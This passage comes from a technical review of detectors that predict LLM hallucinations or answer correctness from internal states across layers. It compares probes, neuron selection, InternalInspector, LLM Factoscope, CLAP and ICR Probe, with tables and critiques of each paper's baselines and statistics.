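Other researchers argue that the signal is concentrated in a few places and that a detector should use those. Orgad and colleagues emphasize the choice of token. They trained probes on every combination of layer and token and found that the signal is strong right after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer tokens and partly recovers toward the end. Probes on the middle to later layers usually did best. In preliminary tests, Orgad and colleagues saw no significant difference between the feed-forward output, the residual state and the attention heads.

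The exact answer token also contains information about the particular answer. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one. A probe on the last prompt token could not do this, because its input would be the same for all 30 answers. Choosing with the probe improved accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question where the model did not clearly favor the right answer.

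Another experiment suggests that these probes mostly detect uncertainty. On TriviaQA, a probe's AUROC was 84–90% for identifying questions to which the model gives many different answers, but only 59–67% for identifying those to which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

All of this is compatible with reading every layer, since a detector could take all 32 layers at the exact answer token. The claims about attention heads and neurons challenge this approach more directly, because they imply that most of a full-depth detector's input is useless.

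The claim that only some attention heads carry a strong truthfulness signal dates from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which scores each head by how well a probe on its output detects truthfulness. While the model writes, the method shifts only the outputs of the highest-scoring heads in the "truthful" direction.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, make the strongest claim for localization. A feed-forward block expands its input into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, then compresses them into the feed-forward state. Gao and colleagues measured how much each neuron in every layer contributed to its block's output. They trained a linear probe on these measurements with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero. They trained it only on questions that the model got right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten. The neurons that raised the predicted chance of hallucination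 made up less than 0.1% of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was 0.002%, or about nine neurons out of 459,000.

On TriviaQA, classifiers using these neurons had accuracies of 70–84% across six models, compared with 56–68% for the same number of random neurons. They usually also did better than random neurons on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, though on the nonexistent things the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 43%, compared with 51% for random neurons. These results don't show that the rest of the network lacks the signal, because nine random neurons are a very weak baseline.

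In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) varied the number of neurons used by the probe. In the best layer of each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them medical, they compared the top-ranked neurons with random ones. Choosing the top-ranked neurons helped when the probe used fewer than about 50. By about 300, random neurons did just as well. With 500 random neurons, AUROC was 1 to 4 points higher than with all the neurons in the layer, which suggests that stacking 32 layers could hurt performance. They conclude that the signal is distributed and redundant.

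Their data support this less well than it appears, because the scores pool four medical datasets with very different error rates. BioMistral got 61% of the MedMCQA questions wrong but under 5% of those in an artificial dataset called PubMedQA-artificial. A probe can therefore do well simply by recognizing the dataset. The published counts imply the following scores for a classifier that knows nothing else:

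| Model | Dataset identity alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 72% | 81% |
| Meditron-7B | 77% | 80% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 76% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67% | 86% |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, most of the "redundant" signal may be the topic and format of the question, which hundreds of neurons would reflect. This might also be why PMC-LLaMA's best layer is 2, 3, 8 or 10 depending on the setup, with nearly identical scores. The result for Llama-3.1 is more convincing because its probe reached 86% within MedMCQA alone and 79% within MedQA alone.

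Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the H-Neurons procedure on two 4-billion-parameter Gemma models. The probes detected hallucinations with AUROC values from 61% to 97% using between two and nine neurons, but the particular neurons they selected were replaceable. In the standard Gemma model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the probe had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps depends on small chance differences in the data. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, two selections shared on average only 45–69% of the neurons that appeared in either.

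### Changing the states a probe reads

If a probe reads a state that causes wrong answers, changing that state should change the answers. *Detection Without Correction* tests this by steering the residual state at the last prompt token, in the probe's best layer. It adds multiples of the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models, at any strength.

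Steering corrected exactly zero answers, which is odd, because if it had changed many, a few should have become correct by luck. Perhaps it changed very few, but the paper reports only how many answers were corrected. The paper also notes that its steering was limited to one layer and one token position at a time, and that other interventions might succeed.

Vankadaru and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on 16 combinations of model and dataset. They steered the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, the main direction of variation in the layer, and the difference between average states. They then compared the effects with those of steering random neurons or unrelated directions. Selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on average and random ones by 0.008, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make correct answers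 more likely. None of the 16 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Several had fewer than 50 wrong answers in the test set, too few to detect a modest effect, but those with more statistical power showed no advantage either.

Two studies did find effects. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of their neurons by factors between 0 and 3, models generally became more compliant as the factor rose. They accepted more false premises, gave in more often when a user challenged a correct answer, and followed more harmful instructions. This shows that the neurons influence behavior, but compliance is not the same as factual accuracy. Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy and found that switching off the selected neurons lowered it by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 points on a biomedical dataset. Both drops are statistically significant, but if the neurons caused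 hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy. They selected neurons with both positive and negative weights, so some of the neurons may have been helping the model answer correctly.

The failures are a problem for repairing answers with a probe, but they matter much less for detection, because a probe can detect wrong answers even if changing the states it reads doesn't correct them. If probes mainly detect uncertainty, as the results of Orgad and colleagues suggest, we should expect steering to fail. Pushing a model's state from "unsure" to "sure" might make it answer more confidently, but it can't supply the name of a capital the model never learned.

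The model may still use the signal despite these failures. If several layers or neurons hold copies of it, the model can use the others when someone alters one. Vankadaru and colleagues therefore leave open whether steering many layers at once would work.

### One signal copied forward or many separate ones

Per-layer scores cannot show whether a detector should read every layer, because they can be the same whether the layers share one piece of evidence or each have their own. Suppose the probes on layers 12 to 28 all have an AUROC of 80%. If layer 12 computes one estimate of whether the answer is right and the later layers pass it on unchanged, reading all of them still gives 80%. If each layer has its own evidence, and the scores are normally distributed with independent errors, two layers together would reach 88% and four would reach 95%.

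Copying is the more natural guess for residual states, since information stays in them unless a later layer deletes it. If the layers in between kept adding new evidence that the probe could read, the scores should keep rising. Flat scores suggest that little new evidence arrives, or that old evidence becomes unreadable about as fast as new evidence appears. In the second case, a detector that reads all layers could recover evidence that a probe can no longer read in the later ones.

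It would help to know whether the probes make the same mistakes. Probes that read copies of one signal should misclassify mostly the same answers, while probes that use separate signals should often disagree. A more direct test is to compare a full-depth detector with the best single-layer probe on the same answers.

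## A classifier on attention, feed-forward and residual states of all layers

InternalInspector (Beigi et al., 2024) is the clearest attempt to combine attention, feed-forward and residual states from every layer. It uses all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, and it beat every baseline in its paper by a wide margin. That margin is poor evidence that using every layer helps, because the baselines were weak and differed from InternalInspector in several ways besides the number of layers. Two detectors from 2023 had already combined many layers with more than one type of input, and one of them gained almost nothing over a well-chosen single layer.

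### From 96 vectors to one score

InternalInspector reads the model's internal states at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer. In each of the 32 layers it saves the residual state h(l), the attention state a(l) and the feed-forward state m(l), each a vector of 4,096 numbers. It arranges each type of state into a grid with one row per layer, then stacks the three grids into a 32 × 4,096 × 3 array of 393,216 numbers.

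Nearly a third of these numbers are redundant. Because h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), the residual and attention states determine the feed-forward states in every layer except the first, where h(0) is missing from the array. Even a linear probe can compute the feed-forward states by subtraction, so including them adds almost no usable information. Including them can still help if it makes the signal easier to learn from limited data.

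An encoder then compresses the array into a short vector, z. Beigi and colleagues tried two encoders. The first is ResNet18, a convolutional network designed for photographs. The array has the same format as a photograph, with layers as its height, features as its width and the three kinds of state in place of red, green and blue. ResNet18 slides small filters across the array, applying the same weights at every position. In the standard version, each of the first filters covers 7 of the language model's layers, 7 neighboring features and all 3 kinds of state. After 17 convolutional layers, the network averages over all remaining positions and outputs 512 numbers.

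The second encoder is an 8-layer transformer that works on vectors of 768 numbers. Transformers usually have an input embedding that converts the data to the width the network uses. Beigi and colleagues left it out and do not explain how states of 4,096 numbers enter the network without it.

With either encoder, a three-layer neural network turns z into a score ĉ between 0 and 1. To limit overfitting, Beigi and colleagues penalize large weights and randomly switch off 10% of the units at each training step. Training takes less than four hours on two A100 GPUs.

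### The two losses

Training adjusts the encoder and the classifier together to minimize the sum of two losses. The classification loss is ordinary cross-entropy over M answers with correctness labels c:

L_cls = −(1/M) Σ [c log ĉ + (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ)]

A right answer with a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a wrong answer with the same score costs 2.30.

The contrastive loss acts on z. It is meant to bring answers with the same label together and drive answers with different labels apart. For each answer, training picks one other answer with the same label, z⁺, and several with the opposite label, z⁻:

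L_contr = −Σ log [exp(z · z⁺ / τ) / Σ exp(z · z⁻ / τ)]

The dot product z · z⁺ is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences.

Suppose z has only two numbers and τ is 1. Two right answers are at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two wrong answers are at (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The first right answer's dot product is 0.8 with the other right answer and 0.6 and 0 with the wrong ones, so its loss is −log(2.23 / (1.82 + 1)) = 0.24. If training moves the wrong answers to (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), their dot products with the first right answer fall to −0.6 and −1, and the loss falls to −log(2.23 / (0.55 + 0.37)) = −0.89.

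A negative loss is unusual. Contrastive losses normally include the matching pair in the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed 1 and the loss cannot fall below zero. The paper's formula has only the opposite-label pairs there, so the loss has no minimum unless something limits the length of the vectors. Doubling every vector in the example lowers the loss from −0.89 to −5.42 without changing the angles between them. Scaling all vectors to length 1 would give the loss a minimum. Beigi and colleagues may well do this in their code, but the paper doesn't mention it or give the value of τ.

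The formula also sums the contrastive loss over all answers but averages the classification loss. Taken literally, this makes the contrastive loss count 64 times as much in a batch of 64. The training evidently worked in some form, since removing the contrastive loss lowered accuracy on all six datasets for Llama-2-7B, but the paper alone doesn't give enough detail to reproduce it exactly.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

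Beigi and colleagues used TriviaQA and MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exams) for factual knowledge, CommonsenseQA and BoolQ (yes-no questions) for commonsense reasoning, and SQuAD and OpenBookQA for reading comprehension. For each dataset, they trained the detector on the training questions and tested it on the test questions.

There were five baselines. The logit-based baseline uses the probability the model assigned to its answer. Temperature scaling first divides the model's raw output scores by a constant, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme. In self-evaluation, the model is prompted to judge whether its own answer is true. CCS and SAPLMA are the probes described earlier, both applied to the last layer. Each cell gives accuracy at the 0.5 threshold, then ECE, both in percent.

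| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | BoolQ | SQuAD | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-based | 45.3 / 20.2 | 41.6 / 24.3 | 57.6 / 14.3 | 53.2 / 25.4 | 52.2 / 29.2 | 46.4 / 30.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 54.3 / 18.1 | 54.6 / 15.4 | 66.7 / 12.0 | 51.2 / 21.2 | 61.2 / 17.8 | 59.4 / 28.7 |
| Self-evaluation | 30.7 / 46.5 | 37.4 / 41.2 | 31.2 / 44.1 | 28.2 / 59.0 | 30.9 / 62.1 | 36.8 / 49.2 |
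| CCS | 55.2 / 28.3 | 51.5 / 24.5 | 50.1 / 23.5 | 56.8 / 19.1 | 58.1 / 24.3 | 50.2 / 23.2 |
| SAPLMA | 59.6 / 16.3 | 60.6 / 14.8 | 57.5 / 12.3 | 59.1 / 19.3 | 61.7 / 12.6 | 60.9 / 15.7 |
| InternalInspector, transformer | 76.9 / 8.1 | 82.9 / 5.1 | 74.2 / 10.2 | 82.7 / 9.9 | 76.7 / 7.8 | 72.3 / 10.2 |
| InternalInspector, ResNet18 | 75.1 / 7.3 | 81.5 / 5.4 | 76.3 / 9.7 | 81.2 / 8.3 | 80.7 / 5.1 | 79.1 / 9.8 |

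With ResNet18, InternalInspector is on average 19 points more accurate than SAPLMA, and its ECE is about half as large. Beigi and colleagues also found that, on every dataset, InternalInspector scored fewer wrong answers above 0.8 than the baselines did. These errors are the most likely to mislead a user.

They then applied the method to HaluEval, a benchmark in which a model has to decide whether a given text contains a hallucination. Here the input includes the answer being judged. The last input token comes after that answer, so its states can reflect what the answer says. After training on 30% of the data, InternalInspector was 69% accurate on question answering, 65% on dialogue and 67% on summaries. SAPLMA, trained on the same data, got 49%, 46% and 42%.

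### How strong the baselines were

SAPLMA's accuracy was below 50% on all three HaluEval tasks, even though it had been trained on the same kind of examples. Always predicting the more common of the two classes would give at least 50%, so these results look more like a failed training run than a fair measure of what one layer contains. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a rerun of many internal-state detectors, SAPLMA was one of the few that consistently beat chance, with an average AUROC of 88% over twelve models on HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark.

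The main results have a similar problem. Self-evaluation was right about only 28–37% of Llama-2-7B's answers. Reversing all its verdicts would give 63–72%, more than any other baseline achieved on any of the six datasets. The average lead of InternalInspector with ResNet18 over the best baseline would then fall from 19 points to 11.5.

One possible explanation is that the model labeled nearly all of its answers true. Self-evaluation accuracy would then be the share of answers that were right, and always predicting "wrong" would score 63–72%. The high ECE values fit this explanation, but it would also mean Llama-2-7B got 28% of BoolQ's yes-no questions right, far worse than random guessing. The paper does not report how many answers were right, so we cannot tell how much better InternalInspector is than a constant guess.

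The paper's text also overstates some of the gains. It reports an average improvement of 20.4 points on commonsense reasoning over "the highest-performing baseline", which refers to SAPLMA. But temperature scaling was 66.7% accurate on CommonsenseQA, nine points better than SAPLMA. Measured against the better baseline on each dataset, the average improvement is about 16 points.

Temperature scaling beat the plain logit-based method by 9 points on TriviaQA and 13 on MMLU. Dividing the logits by a constant usually changes the order of the scores very little, so most of this improvement probably comes from moving scores across the 0.5 threshold. Some of InternalInspector's lead could come from the same effect. AUROC would settle this, but Beigi and colleagues report only accuracy and ECE.

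The comparison with SAPLMA changes at least four things at once: InternalInspector uses more layers, more kinds of state, an encoder with about 11 million parameters instead of a network with about 1.1 million, and a contrastive loss. The two methods may not have received the same text either, because Beigi and colleagues describe their SAPLMA baseline as working on a true-or-false version of the question. They also did not tune the layer for SAPLMA. Azaria and Mitchell's experiments showed a 12-point difference between the middle and last layers, and a similar gain from tuning would close most of the 15.5-point gap on TriviaQA.

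The published version of the paper adds two more language models. On Mistral 7B, the ResNet18 version has accuracies of 71–84%, similar to those for Llama-2-7B. On GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, the same version scored between 41% and 52%, and below 50% on five of the six datasets. Beigi and colleagues write that these results "align closely" with those for Llama. InternalInspector does beat the baselines on GPT2-XL, but a trained classifier that is less accurate than a constant guess has not learned anything useful about correctness. Perhaps the labels or the threshold were wrong for this model, or the numbers are not plain accuracy. Until someone explains them, they are a reason to be cautious about the other tables.

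### Convolution over features in arbitrary order

Beigi and colleagues suggest that ResNet18 works well because it captures the local structure of the internal states. In a photograph, neighboring pixels usually belong to the same object, and an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. ResNet18 exploits both facts by applying small filters with the same weights at every position.

Only the layer direction of the state array has anything like this structure. Layer 15 computes its states from those of layer 14, for example, but the order of the features within a layer is arbitrary. One could shuffle the 4,096 features of Llama-2-7B, rearrange its weights to match, and get a model that gives the same answer to every question. A linear probe retrained on the shuffled states would do equally well, since it has a separate weight for each feature, but the shuffle would change which features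 are adjacent in ResNet18's input.

Sharing weights across features is also a disadvantage. If feature 1,000 rises when the model is uncertain and feature 3,000 falls, a probe can give them opposite weights, but a convolutional filter applies the same weights to both. The network can partly recover positions from the edges of the image and from patterns in the surrounding features, but a linear probe doesn't have to learn them because it has a separate weight for each feature.

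The results don't show a clear benefit from local structure either. On Llama-2-7B, ResNet18 was more accurate than the transformer on three datasets and less accurate on the other three, although it was better calibrated on five of the six. On Mistral 7B, it did better on all six. A direct test would be to shuffle the features in the same way for every answer and retrain ResNet18. If accuracy stayed the same, the order of the features would not matter. Beigi and colleagues do not report such a test.

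ResNet18 may do well because some useful quantities don't depend on the order of the features, such as the overall size of the attention state in layer 20 or how much the residual state grows between two layers. Filters followed by averaging are well suited to measuring these quantities. If the encoder learns to measure them, a few numbers per layer might replace most of the 393,216 inputs.

### LLM Factoscope

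An earlier detector, *LLM Factoscope* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2023), used ResNet18 on even less orderly data. It also read every layer at the last input token, but it didn't use the attention, feed-forward or residual states directly. Its largest input consists of the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, and Llama-2-7B has 11,008 of these per layer, or 352,256 in total.

The other three inputs come from the logit lens, which Kim and colleagues also use. It applies the model's output head to every layer. From the resulting predictions, He and colleagues take the rank of the word the model eventually produces, the similarity between the ten most likely words in adjacent layers, and the probabilities of those ten words. For example, when GPT2-XL correctly named the director of *The Shining*, the rank of "Stanley" rose after layer 22 and stayed high, whereas in a wrong answer the rank was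 still fluctuating after layer 35.

Three ResNet18 networks encode the neurons, similarities and probabilities, and a recurrent network, which reads the layers one after the other, encodes the ranks. Each outputs 24 numbers, and a final layer merges the 96 into a vector of 64. The training loss compares an answer with one of the same label and one of the opposite label:

L = max(distance to same label − distance to opposite label + 1, 0)

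Unlike InternalInspector's contrastive loss, this loss cannot fall below zero. It reaches zero, and stops moving the answers apart, once the opposite-label answer is farther away than the same-label answer by at least 1. To classify a new answer, the detector finds the nearest of 100 labeled examples and copies its label.

He and colleagues generated their questions from tables of facts, with prompts such as "The athlete Ole Jacob Bangstad represents the country of". They balanced right and wrong answers within each type of fact, which makes accuracy easier to interpret than in the InternalInspector experiments. Across six models, LLM Factoscope had an accuracy of 96–98%, and SAPLMA had 80–86%. On Llama-2-7B, SAPLMA's accuracy was 84%, compared with only about 60% in the experiments of Beigi and colleagues. The questions differ, but this is another sign that SAPLMA can do much better than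 it did there.

LLM Factoscope mostly kept its lead over SAPLMA on types of fact it hadn't been trained on. He et al. left out one type at a time, such as books and their authors, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. Averaged over three types, LLM Factoscope was 9 to 16 points more accurate than SAPLMA on five models, but 4 points less accurate on StableLM-7B. They attribute this partly to StableLM-7B having fewer layers. A simpler explanation is that the training set had 3,445 examples for StableLM-7B and more than 21,000 for every other model.

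Adding the logit-lens inputs to the neurons improved accuracy on GPT2-XL only slightly, so most of the detector's accuracy seems to come from the neurons of all layers. A baseline using one layer's neurons was 88% accurate on this model, compared with 96% for the full detector. This is better evidence that using all layers helps than anything in the main InternalInspector results, since both detectors use the same kind of input. But He and colleagues don't explain how they chose the baseline's layer or show that its encoder was equally strong.

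Residual features at least keep their positions from layer to layer, whereas each feed-forward block numbers its neurons independently. Neuron 500 in layer 10 has no particular relation to neuron 500 in layer 11, so the neuron image has no meaningful neighbors in either direction for convolution to use. When He and colleagues replaced the convolutional ResNet18 for the neurons with fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every input, accuracy fell only slightly. It fell to 74% when they did the same for the similarities between likely words, an input whose order is meaningful.

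### One probe per block

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, took a more modest approach and compared it with a stronger baseline. They trained one small probe on the output of every attention block and one on the output of every feed-forward block in Llama-2-13B. The model has 40 layers, so this gives 80 probes. A logistic regression then combines their predictions:

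p = σ(Σ β(l, k) × p(l, k))

Here p(l, k) is the prediction of the probe on block k of layer l, β(l, k) is its learned weight, and σ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The last step therefore has about 80 learned weights instead of hundreds of thousands.

The probes detect hallucinations in summaries of news articles, in dialogue based on a given sentence, and in restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. A hallucination here is anything the supplied text does not support, even if it is true, so the label is related to correctness but not the same as it. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each response.

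CH-Wang and colleagues used validation data to choose the best single probe and compared it with the combination. These probes pool the states of all tokens in the response. The scores are F1, which combines the share of hallucinated responses that a detector flags with the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated.

| Detector | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
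| Random guessing at the best rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Best single probe | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| All 80 probes combined | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The combination's gain of one or two hundredths is not statistically significant. CH-Wang and colleagues found no evidence that probes at different layers detect different kinds of hallucination, which is consistent with the network copying one signal forward. Combining only feed-forward probes worked slightly but significantly better than combining only attention probes.

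Their method could miss some of the benefit of combining layers, because the final regression takes only the outputs of the 80 probes as input. A weighted sum of these outputs works reasonably well if each layer holds part of the evidence, but it doesn't help if an answer is right exactly when two features in different layers match. InternalInspector's encoder could in principle find such a pattern. Nobody has yet shown that correctness signals take this form, and until someone does, the small gain over a properly chosen single layer is the more informative result.

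### Detectors since 2025

Most later detectors that combine several internal signals use only part of InternalInspector's input. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) uses a detector with about 5 million parameters that combines last-layer residual states with attention weights but leaves out the feed-forward states. For models that process images and text, *EnsemHalDet* (2026) trains separate detectors on the attention-head outputs and residual states of every layer, then combines their predictions.

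BEATRICE, a detector from *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026), uses all three kinds of state, but reads only the residual state in full, at a single layer chosen on validation data (layer 17 of Qwen3.5-9B). From each attention and feed-forward state in every layer, it takes two numbers per token: the length of the vector, and how much adding that vector raises the score of the word the model produced. It also uses summaries of the attention weights and output probabilities. Convolution makes more sense here because the filters slide along the tokens, which have a natural order.

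Liu and colleagues trained BEATRICE on three datasets of questions that require several facts, and tested it on those and on three datasets left out of training. The table shows AUROC when Qwen answered from memory.

| Detector | Training datasets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 79.5% | 88.9% | 78.5% | 84.3% |
| BEATRICE, residual state of layer 17 only | 83.4% | 91.7% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
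| BEATRICE, all signals | 83.9% | 92.4% | 81.4% | 87.4% |

A classifier on one layer's residual state achieves nearly all of the performance, and adding all the other signals raises AUROC by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues see more potential in combining signals, because classifiers on the weaker signals are right about a third to a half of the answers that the residual-state classifier misclassifies. But random guessing would also be right about half of them, so this is not evidence that the signals complement each other. The AUROC gains are evidence of that, but they are small. They also include the contribution of the output probabilities, so they don't isolate the effect of using more layers.

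InternalInspector has had at least one independent test. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for five models that answer questions about images. They kept the three-channel array but read the last token after the response rather than before it. They trained all probes on 20,000 questions from one dataset and tested them on that dataset and six others. Every trained method got 50 rounds of tuning and five training runs with different random seeds, which made the comparison with the baselines much fairer than in the original paper.

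InternalInspector was one of the two strongest baselines. The other was P(IK), short for "I know", which probes the model's state before the model answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' detector reads only the last layer at the last prompt token and has between a quarter and an eighteenth of InternalInspector's parameters, yet it had a higher AUROC on all five models. It is also trained on each question with the image blacked out, and learns to give right answers a higher score when the real image is present. The result shows that a detector reading one layer can outperform one that reads all layers with a large encoder, if its training signal is better. It doesn't show that one layer contains as much information as all of them, because the extra training signal may account for the lead.

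## Detectors that treat the layers as a sequence

InternalInspector's convolution relies partly on the order of the features in a state, which is arbitrary. Several other detectors rely only on the order of the layers. They track one token's residual state, or an average over the answer's tokens, from layer to layer. Some give the whole series of states to a classifier. Others first reduce each layer to one or two numbers, such as how far the state moved or how confident the prediction would be if the model stopped at that layer.

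### Cross-Layer Attention Probing

Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP), the detector from Suresh and colleagues, is a small transformer that takes layers as input where a language model takes words. It starts from the residual states of all layers at the end-of-sequence token. For Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B, these are 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers. A learned matrix W shortens each one to 128 numbers:

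z(l) = W h(l)

All layers share the same W. In front of the 32 short vectors, CLAP places a learned summary token, which starts out identical for every answer. One or two transformer layers then process the sequence. In each attention head, the summary token collects information from the layers in proportions α:

update = Σ α(l) v(l), where α(l) ∝ exp(q · k(l) / √d)

The head computes the query q from the summary token, and the key k(l) and value v(l) from z(l). Here d is the dimension of q, and the proportions add up to 1. A linear classifier then converts the summary token into a score. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy.

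A linear probe on stacked layers has one fixed weight for each number in each layer. CLAP's weighting of the layers depends on the answer, so it can draw mostly on layer 14 for one answer and on layer 22 for another. This would help if the best layer changes from answer to answer. However, a transformer ignores the order of its inputs unless it is also given their positions, and the paper's description of CLAP doesn't include them. CLAP may therefore have to recognize each layer from its state, which is probably not hard.

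The version with two transformer layers has 1.1 million parameters on Llama-7B, about as many as SAPLMA's network. The paper also gives a detector size of 15,000 parameters for a language model with 2 billion parameters, which can't be right. Gemma-2B has states of 2,048 numbers, so W alone would need 262,144 parameters.

### CLAP against last-layer probes

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and StrategyQA, whose yes-no questions take several steps of reasoning. They used five models, two of which, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, are fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. The baselines were a linear probe and a neural network on the last layer, a linear probe on the single attention head that did best on validation data, and the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which needs no training. The table shows AUROC averaged over the tasks, for answers each model produced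 by always choosing the most likely next token.

| Model | Output entropy | Best attention head | Last layer, linear | Last layer, neural network | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 69.0% | 64.0% | 77.7% | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | 78.6% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 86.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.4% | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 62.8% | 73.5% | 70.2% | 71.2% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.7% | 66.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 68.1% |

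CLAP beats the better of the two last-layer probes by 0.1 to 1.6 points, and on individual tasks the difference ranges from −0.7 to 2.4 points. These gains are small, given that the baseline was restricted to the last layer. On Gemma-2B, the attention-head probe beat CLAP using the output of a single head, which could be selected from any layer.

Output entropy wins on Llama-3.1, but only because of StrategyQA. On TriviaQA, CLAP leads by 86.3% to 83.3%. On StrategyQA, CLAP scores 50.0%, which is guessing, and entropy scores 56.0%. That test set has only about 120 wrong answers, so the standard error is around 3 points and even the entropy result is not far from chance. (Suresh and colleagues left out Natural Questions for this model because over 95% of its answers were wrong.)

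They also trained the probes on eight or ten more answers per question, sampled at random from the model. CLAP's average lead over the better last-layer probe then ranged from −0.1 to 2.2 points on the most likely answers and from 0 to 2.0 points on the sampled ones. The largest gain on a single task was 4.6 points, for Llama-7B on StrategyQA.

How answers were grouped into training batches affected AUROC far more than the number of layers did. On Llama-7B's sampled answers, putting all answers to a question in the same batch, instead of mixing them at random, raised CLAP's AUROC from 81.3% to 89.9% and the linear last-layer probe's from 77.5% to 88.8%. CLAP's lead over the probe shrank from 3.8 points to 1.1.

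Suresh and colleagues call this fine-grained detection, meaning that CLAP can tell right from wrong among several answers to one question. Their AUROC also compares answers to different questions, so a detector could score well by recognizing hard questions. Using CLAP to help the model choose an answer is a more direct test. Across six combinations of model and dataset, 42.1% of the default answers were right. DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the last layer's predictions with those of earlier layers, raised this to 49.1%. Switching to DoLa only when CLAP flagged the default answer raised it to 53.8%. CLAP also did better than last-layer probes used in the same way.

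### Attention or plain concatenation

Unlike a last-layer probe, CLAP reads all layers and uses attention to combine them. To separate the effects of these two differences, Suresh and colleagues tested two simpler ways of combining the layers. The first, max-pooling, keeps the largest value of each feature across the 32 layers and gives the resulting 4,096 numbers to a linear classifier. The second shortens each state as CLAP does, joins the 32 short vectors end to end, and classifies the result. The table gives AUROC on Llama-7B, with the last-layer probe from the main experiment for comparison.

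| Detector | Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 4,000 | 82.0% | 85.9% |
| Max-pooling over all layers | 4,000 | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Concatenation, 128 numbers per layer | 528,000 | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| Concatenation, 256 numbers per layer | 1 million | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| Concatenation, 512 numbers per layer | 2.1 million | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| Concatenation, 4,096 numbers per layer | 16.9 million | 83.1% | 87.1% |
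| CLAP, one transformer layer | 862,000 | 81.8% | 85.8% |
| CLAP, two transformer layers | 1.1 million | 82.0% | 86.6% |

Every version of concatenation does slightly better than CLAP on both datasets, and the smallest has half as many parameters as CLAP. Suresh and colleagues mention no nonlinear step between the shortening step and the classifier. If there is none, concatenation is a linear probe on all layers, and it gains about one point over a linear probe on the last layer. Adding attention, as CLAP does, then removes some or all of that gain. Suresh and colleagues argue that attention helps on unfamiliar data instead.

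Max-pooling over all layers does worse than using the last layer alone. It keeps only each feature's highest value, so it loses which layer that value came from and any information in the lower values.

Compressing the states has little effect on CLAP's performance. In a separate test on validation data, its AUROC on TriviaQA stayed between 83.8% and 84.4% whether it kept 128 numbers per layer or all 4,096, and whether it had one transformer layer or two. On StrategyQA, longer vectors sometimes helped, by up to about 2 points. Most of the usable signal therefore seems to fit into far fewer numbers than each state contains, which is encouraging for detectors on larger models.

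### How each update relates to attention

Some detectors use the update that each layer makes to the residual state. A linear probe on stacked layers can compute these updates by subtraction, but it cannot compute their lengths or their angles to other vectors, because these are nonlinear functions of the states. Adding the lengths and angles as inputs could let the probe use information it would otherwise miss.

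Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, measure whether each update points toward the tokens that the model is attending to. ICR stands for "information contribution to residual stream". For token i in a given layer, they project the update, Δh(i) = a(i) + m(i), onto the residual state of every token j in the context:

p(i, j) = Δh(i) · h(j) / ‖h(j)‖

(The printed formula divides by the length of h(i), but the explanation below it refers to h(j).) A softmax turns the projections into proportions P that add up to 1. The attention weights, averaged over all heads, give a second set of proportions, Q. Only the tokens with the most attention count. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets:

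ICR = ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R), where R = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P log₂(P / R). The score is 0 if the proportions match and approaches 1 as they differ more. For example, if attention is split 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens, the score is 0 when the update's projections are split the same way, 0.15 when they are split evenly, and 0.53 when they are split 0.1 to 0.9.

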